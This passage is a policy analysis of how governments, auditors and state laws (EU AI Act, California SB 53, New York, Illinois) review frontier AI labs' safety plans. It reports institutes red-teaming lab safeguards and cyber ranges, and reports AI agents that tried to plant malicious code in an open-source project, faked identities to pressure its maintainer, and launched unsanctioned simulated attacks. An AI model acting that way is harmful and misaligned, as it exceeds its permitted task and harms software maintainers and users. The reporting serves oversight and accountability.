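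Governments can also act on a finding. If a test shows that a model can break into widely used software, officials can warn the operators of hospitals and power stations before the model's release. A reviewer bound by an ordinary NDA might need the lab's permission to warn anyone. The June order set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, and it gave trusted partners early access partly to help them strengthen their defences.

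Rival labs may also be more willing to share secrets with a government than with one another. An institute that has studied four companies' safety filters can tell one company that its filter is unusually weak without revealing how the others work. The nonprofit METR has done something similar, but government officials face stronger penalties for leaks. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

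Government testers can still make mistakes despite these advantages. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during routine cyber testing by the UK institute in late July 2026. The agents also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute disclosed the incident itself and, on 1 October, published an account of the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. This was a creditable response, but no outsider appears to have published an investigation of the institute like the one METR carried out at OpenAI.

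### Freedom of information

Freedom-of-information laws apply to both institutes, so information that labs share with them could become public, but exemptions cover most of what labs would want to protect.

In the US, the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company has given the government. In 2019, the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy, and that the company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause substantial harm. Separate exemptions cover properly classified information and officials' internal deliberations before a decision.

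The form of the contract can also protect confidentiality. Federal laboratories often use cooperative research and development agreements, and the US centre has one with OpenMined, a nonprofit. The law lets an agency withhold some results of research done under these agreements for up to five years. It is unclear whether the centre's agreements with AI labs take this form.

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information obtained from an outside party if disclosing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over. It also exempts information whose disclosure would harm commercial interests or national security, but in those cases officials must weigh secrecy against the public interest. Anything from the intelligence agencies is absolutely exempt.

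If the invented lab whose monitoring was off for nine days told the US centre in confidence about the gap, the centre would probably refuse a journalist's request for the record, because the lab treats the information as private and shared it on that basis. The request would have a slightly better chance in the UK, where a court can excuse a breach of confidence that serves the public interest. Officials there would have to consider whether the gap was serious enough for that defence to succeed, though a cautious official would probably still refuse.

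Labs can therefore be fairly confident that journalists won't get their documents, and the public can't use these laws as a substitute for published findings. The exemptions don't stop an institute from publishing an overall judgement of a lab's safety plan, as METR does. Whether an institute can do so depends on its agreement with the lab and what its minister wants.

### September 2025: testing the safeguards

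On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of months of work with the two institutes. The testers looked for ways around the companies' safeguards, reported what they found, and tried again after the companies had fixed the problems. Both labs gave them access that ordinary users don't have, including versions of their systems with some or all of the protections removed and non-public details of how the safeguards worked.

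The US centre examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user. It found two new security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and an attack using them worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute focused on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic described several kinds of weakness in the filters on its Claude models. One was serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards, because patching that case alone would not have fixed the underlying problem.

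The institutes checked safeguards here, and the results bear directly on the labs' plans because both companies' safety frameworks called for strong protection against biological misuse in models of this kind. A flaw in the filters therefore weakened the case for releasing the models. The speed of the repairs suggests that the arrangement worked well as a way to improve products.

It worked less well as a check that the public could use. Most of the detail came from the companies, and neither institute published a judgement on whether the repaired safeguards met the standard in the lab's framework. A dozen reports might mean that the filters were poor or that the testers were very good. To tell which, readers would want to know how long each weakness took to find. If the first took an hour and the twelfth took three weeks, the safeguards were probably getting much stronger.

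Access was also sometimes more limited. For its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later the same month, the UK institute received an early snapshot on 22 September, a week before the release. The Future of Life Institute records that the UK institute looked for signs of misalignment, such as efforts at self-preservation, and changed features of the test environment to see what caused the model's behaviour. The UK institute was studying the model's tendencies in this case, and a week left little time to examine Anthropic's argument about them.

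### December 2026: testing the models

On 1 December 2026, the UK institute published the results of much harder cyber tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or AI systems can practise attacks. This one imitated a company with hardened defences, and its designers had not planted a way in.

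Both OpenAI models took over the network unaided in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did so. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, low enough that an attacker could repeat the attack against many targets. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

The conditions favoured the models because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. But these simplifications only slightly weaken the case for a Critical rating, since the models also did original security research and succeeded often enough that they could still succeed at a much harder task.

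In this case the institute checked only the models. Its result is outside evidence for one step in OpenAI's plan, deciding which threshold the models had crossed. A Critical rating also calls for safeguards during development, and a test with the safeguards off can't show whether those were adequate. To judge that, someone would have to look at who inside OpenAI could use the models, what the monitoring covered and how well the company protected the weights.

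The institute was also confirming a rating that OpenAI had already given its own models, which was the highest available, so the lab had little reason to dispute the result. A harder test of the arrangement would be a case where the lab rated a model below a threshold but the institute's results put it above that threshold, especially if the lab had already announced a release date.

### Institutes elsewhere and joint tests

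In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Joint testing lets each institute compare its results with the other's. If they give the same model similar tasks and get very different scores, at least one of them has probably made a setup mistake that it might never have noticed by testing alone.

The two also belong to an international network of public bodies that includes Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. In 2025 members jointly tested AI agents in several languages, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean or Swahili. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI, according to NIST. This work helps standardise tests, but most members probably have less access to unreleased American models than the UK does, so they can add little to the review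 of a confidential plan.

Chinese developers can turn to a state tester in their own country. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked on "general safety issues" with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is under a government ministry. Several Chinese models have downloadable weights, so the US centre can test them without an agreement. In 2026 it published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

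### Money, publication and political direction

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

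The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still issues guidance, including a draft on measuring whether AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. This guidance may improve other people's tests, but it does not show the public what the centre found in the unreleased models it has seen.

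Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. Others thought the move might bring the centre more influence and money.

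An adviser close to the president has a better chance of stopping a dangerous release than one in a small technical unit, but also has more to lose by giving unwelcome advice. Without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the advice changes after the move. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to a new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

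The UK government has answered the charge of secrecy mainly by publishing. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's first public overview, which is based on two years of tests, as a way to cut through hype and misinformation. The institute also names models when it reports worrying results. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This record is much better than the American one, but it covers only tests of models and safeguards. The institute has published nothing comparable to METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

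British ministers have their own interests too. The UK government (2025) says AI is central to its "mission of national renewal", and Butcher reports that the government also plans to use frontier AI to defend its departments against cyberattacks. If ministers had just signed a contract with an AI supplier, a finding that the supplier's safety plan was unsound would be inconvenient for them.

### Governments as customers and opponents

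The US centre has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement. This could make labs more likely to act on the centre's findings, because a lab that ignored a serious weakness might lose a sale. It also gives labs a reason to be careful about what they tell the centre.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how hostile such a relationship can become. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's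 ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

During that dispute, Anthropic was still working with the government on access to its newest models. The NSA, which is part of the same department, decides which models the access scheme covers. A frank safety plan describes incidents, weak monitoring and the ways a company can alter a model's behaviour. These details would help a reviewer, but some might also help the Pentagon's lawyers. There is no public evidence that testers have passed on information in this way, but a sensible company would want a firm promise that they won't.

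The June order calls for "appropriate" rules on how the government may use what it receives. A rule that kept a lab's safety records from officials who buy from the lab or are fighting it in court would protect both the reviews and the company. In September, outsiders still could not check whether the August framework contains such a rule, because the White House had not published it.

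## What the law requires and protects

Nearly all the outside checks that labs have accepted so far were voluntary. As of December 2026, no US law in force requires a lab to let an outsider check its plan for severe risks. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The EU already expects outsiders to evaluate the most capable models, but mainly through a code that companies choose to sign.

### The EU's code and the AI Office

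The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties began in August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

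The requirement for an outside evaluator comes from the Code of Practice of July 2025, not from the Act itself. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions. A lab can skip the outside evaluation if, by its own comparison, the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. The shortage of evaluators is also a valid excuse if the lab searched early for a qualified one and found nobody, but the lab must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

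The code also entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", and the code doesn't specify when each is necessary. One lab might only let evaluators send prompts while another gives them access to the model's internals, and both could argue that they had complied.

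The code is stronger on what the regulator receives. Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, their safety framework and a report on each model, normally without redactions. The report must include any available findings from outside evaluators or explain why there were none. The public may get only a summary, but AI Office officials can read passages that a lab has cut from its public documents. No official in California or Illinois has a clear right to do that.

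If a lab's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied, or if a systemic risk needs investigation, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. The lab would not choose these experts and could not exclude them after a critical report. Officials and experts must by law protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain.

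These powers concern models more than companies. An expert could test whether a model evades monitoring, but might find it harder to examine how a lab's managers reached a decision.

### California's disclosure law

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage.

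The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. A company could meet this requirement by writing that it seldom uses third parties. But if its framework promises an outside review, the company must have one done, because the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

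This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is useful, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to weaken those promises. Google DeepMind's promise to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate" would be very hard to break because its wording is so loose.

When a large company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

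METR applied four tests to Anthropic's redactions. These rules roughly cover the first two, which concern what kind of material the lab removed and whether its reasons were good. The law has no equivalent of the other two, so a company doesn't have to weigh its interests against the public's or disclose whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusion. The law also doesn't assign anyone to compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

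Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large companies send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. They could alert the state to a danger that never appears in a product, but the state would still rely on the companies' own accounts.

The computing threshold leaves a gap, because a lab's framework doesn't have to cover a model that is just as dangerous but was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The law partly addresses this by requiring the state's technology department to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.

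### Whom an employee may safely tell

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only for disclosures to certain people. The protection applies to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frameworks, reports and incidents.

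The company can't use a contract to prevent such a disclosure or punish someone for making it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Other employees can report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

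A private evaluator such as METR is not on the list of protected recipients. The issue came up in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law and AI, as saying that existing law protects California whistleblowers from dismissal only when they go to the government or law enforcement, or report internally. He knew of no law protecting disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He did not yet have a firm opinion on the dismissals, and pointed out that they could be wrong even if they were legal.

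The text of SB 53 supports his reading. The term "federal authority" probably covers the US government's AI testing centre, but the UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a foreign government and METR is not part of any government. An employee could therefore report the same danger to all three and be protected by this law only for telling the US centre.

If the law protected disclosure to any private group, an employee could send trade secrets to anyone who claimed to work on safety, and the company could do little about it. That is a good argument for keeping the list short, but the list also leaves out reviewers the company has invited in, so employees who answer their questions depend on the company's permission. A narrower change would protect those employees when the reviewer is under contract to the company and the questions fall within the agreed subject.

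Suppose the lab in the invented case, whose monitoring was off for nine days, had promised constant monitoring in its published framework. The gap would then violate the framework and therefore the law. SB 53 would protect a covered employee from dismissal for reporting the gap to the attorney general, even if no harm had followed, but not for telling a visiting reviewer instead.

Reviewers have even less protection, because they are not the lab's employees. The Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public, but SB 53 does not override a reviewer's NDA. The nine-day gap probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, since the definition mostly covers death, injury, or a model that deceives its developer in ways that seriously increase the risk.

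### New York's law and the first compulsory audit

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law, with a few important differences. Large developers must publish frameworks, follow them and report safety incidents, but don't need an outside audit.

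One difference is that New York's law gives broad powers to make and enforce rules to the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department is used to reading confidential company records. It could perhaps use its powers to ask for more evidence about outside assessments, but lawmakers did not include an audit requirement in the law.

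Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, copies much of California's law and adds a requirement for a yearly independent audit. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in January 2028. A company that first meets the size threshold after that has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

The company picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A conflict of interest doesn't automatically disqualify an individual auditor, but the audit report must list it.

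The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company may require confidentiality, make the auditor read documents on its premises, and restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take notes may struggle to write the detailed report the law requires. The law also leaves open whether "materials" include the models, and who decides when the two sides disagree about what is necessary.

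The auditor's main task is to check whether the company has substantially complied with the part of the law on frameworks. The report must describe any material deviations, recommend improvements, assess internal controls in detail and explain what the auditor examined. This is an audit in the strict sense, because the auditor measures the company against its own framework and a short list of legal duties, and does not judge whether the framework is good enough.

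One of those duties could widen the audit, because the same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. To check compliance, an auditor would have to compare the company's public claims with its internal evidence, much as METR did with Anthropic's claims about how much AI was speeding up its research. A cautious auditor might only ask whether anyone had complained about a statement, while a more determined one could treat the rule as grounds for examining the main argument of a risk report.

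The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get the redacted version. The law gives them no explicit right to demand the full report, though any full copy they hold is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The company makes the redactions after the auditor has finished, and nobody has to confirm that the public version still represents the full report fairly. Auditors could fix this by reserving the right in their contracts to attach a statement about the redactions, as METR has done.

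Even so, the public would have a better chance of learning about the nine-day gap under this law than under most of METR's agreements. If the framework had promised constant monitoring and the auditor found the gap and considered it material, the report would have to include it. The company could remove material only to protect security or trade secrets, or for legal reasons. A fault it had already repaired would be hard to remove on any of those grounds.

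The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that must be audited. A company that fails to have an audit done can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. The requirement applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, although the bad publicity might also cost the company a lot.

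Illinois's whistleblower protections resemble California's, but also cover reports to a state emergency agency. The law doesn't list the auditor that the state requires the company to hire as a protected recipient, so an employee who volunteers a worrying fact to that auditor would have no explicit protection under it.

### Registering and licensing auditors

California has instead started to regulate the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed two bills on 9 September. Assembly Bill 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

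According to the bill summary published by the news organisation CalMatters, a registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. This would rule out the job offer in Bak-Coleman's example. Audit firms also may not retaliate against their own staff for whistleblowing.

SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks, so a reviewer who checks whether a lab's monitoring works as the lab promised in its framework might be doing an audit of this kind. METR and university teams may need to register, even if they don't call their work an audit. It would be unfortunate if a register meant to improve audits discouraged academics from doing occasional reviews.

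The other law, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risk. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until January 2028 to publish criteria and procedures for recognising these auditors and for suspending them over conflicts of interest or security lapses. They may charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on the result. They must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

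California's SB 813 states that no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) referred to the state's "new audit requirements". The law offers a modest incentive for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Virginia enacted its own framework for verification organisations in April 2026. LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) describes it as covering assessments against best practices for preventing injury and property damage.

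California requires independent audits of how companion chatbot operators protect children, but not of how AI labs plan to prevent a catastrophe. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe the chatbot law, signed in September, in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

The main laws answer four basic questions as follows:

| Law | Must an outsider check the plan? | Who chooses the outsider? | Who sees the result? | How are secrets protected? |
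|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories must have their models evaluated, with two exceptions | The lab, or the Commission for its own evaluations | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Officials and experts have a duty of confidentiality; public versions can omit sensitive details |
| California, SB 53 | No | The lab, if it uses one | The public gets a summary of outsiders' involvement | Redactions, with reasons; originals kept for five years |
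| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | The lab, if it uses one | No outside audit report to publish | Broadly as in California |
| Illinois, audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year, for compliance | The lab, with limits on financial ties | The lab sees everything; the state and public see a redacted report | On-site reading, limits on notes, confidentiality terms and redactions |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The client, from registered auditors once the register is in force | Depends on the audit; recognised verifiers report on their methods | Verifiers can redact their yearly reports, with reasons |

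### Should outside review be compulsory?

Voluntary review covers only the labs that agree to it. All five of METR's published reviews of risk reports concerned Anthropic, so the public learns nothing from them about labs that never asked for one. A lab with a weak plan has the least reason to invite a review because it has the most to lose. A careful lab that invites one may also be at a disadvantage if the reviewer publishes its faults while a rival's stay hidden. Compulsory review would remove that disadvantage, which may be one reason some labs support it. Xinhua reports that OpenAI backed both of California's September bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

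Governments can strengthen the incentives for audits without requiring every lab to have one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to demand audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, and to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. A lab could still refuse an audit, but would lose customers. These measures would have little effect on a lab that uses its most dangerous models only internally and doesn't need government contracts.

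Opponents can point to the shortage of assessors, which is more or less serious depending on how thorough the audits have to be. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks and covered one subject. If an Illinois audit spent half as long on each of the ten subjects in a framework, and the law covered eight labs, the audits would take about 1,120 person-weeks a year, or the work of roughly 24 full-time staff. The few hundred specialists in the field could probably manage this, though not if several states each required a separate audit, or if the auditors also had to look for deliberate deception.

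Box-ticking seems the more serious problem. If auditors only check compliance, a lab that promises to investigate every monitoring alert within 24 hours can fail an audit, while one that promises to investigate alerts "as appropriate" almost can't. Over time, other labs would learn to write similarly vague frameworks.

Auditors could avoid this by judging whether a framework is good enough, but they would need a standard to judge it against. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection to AB 1405, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. It called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and argued that a register without such standards would lead to audits of uneven quality. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, also objected to California creating its own rules while national and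 international standards were still developing.

Lawmakers have partly dealt with the worry about duplicated audits. California's agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practical and avoid repeating other audits. Illinois will let a company follow a federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits that are at least as strict. There is no similar exemption for a company that has passed another state's audit.

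The lack of standards is a weaker reason to wait, because people usually write standards after seeing what goes wrong in practice. METR's redaction statements and assurance checklist, for example, came out of reviews. But audits done before standards exist should state plainly how little they cover, so that readers don't mistake a pass for compliance as proof of safety.

Compulsory audits could also replace voluntary arrangements that give outsiders better access. Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside, though no law required it to. A lab that has to pay for a yearly audit might decide that this is enough outside scrutiny and stop inviting anyone else. Its staff might also write less down if they expect an auditor to read it. Legislators can't force a lab to be as open as one that volunteers, but they can guarantee a minimum level of access that remains even if the lab changes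 its mind.

Illinois's first audits can begin on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for publishing its criteria for verifiers. The first Illinois auditors may therefore have official criteria for a competent auditor, but not yet for an adequate safety plan.
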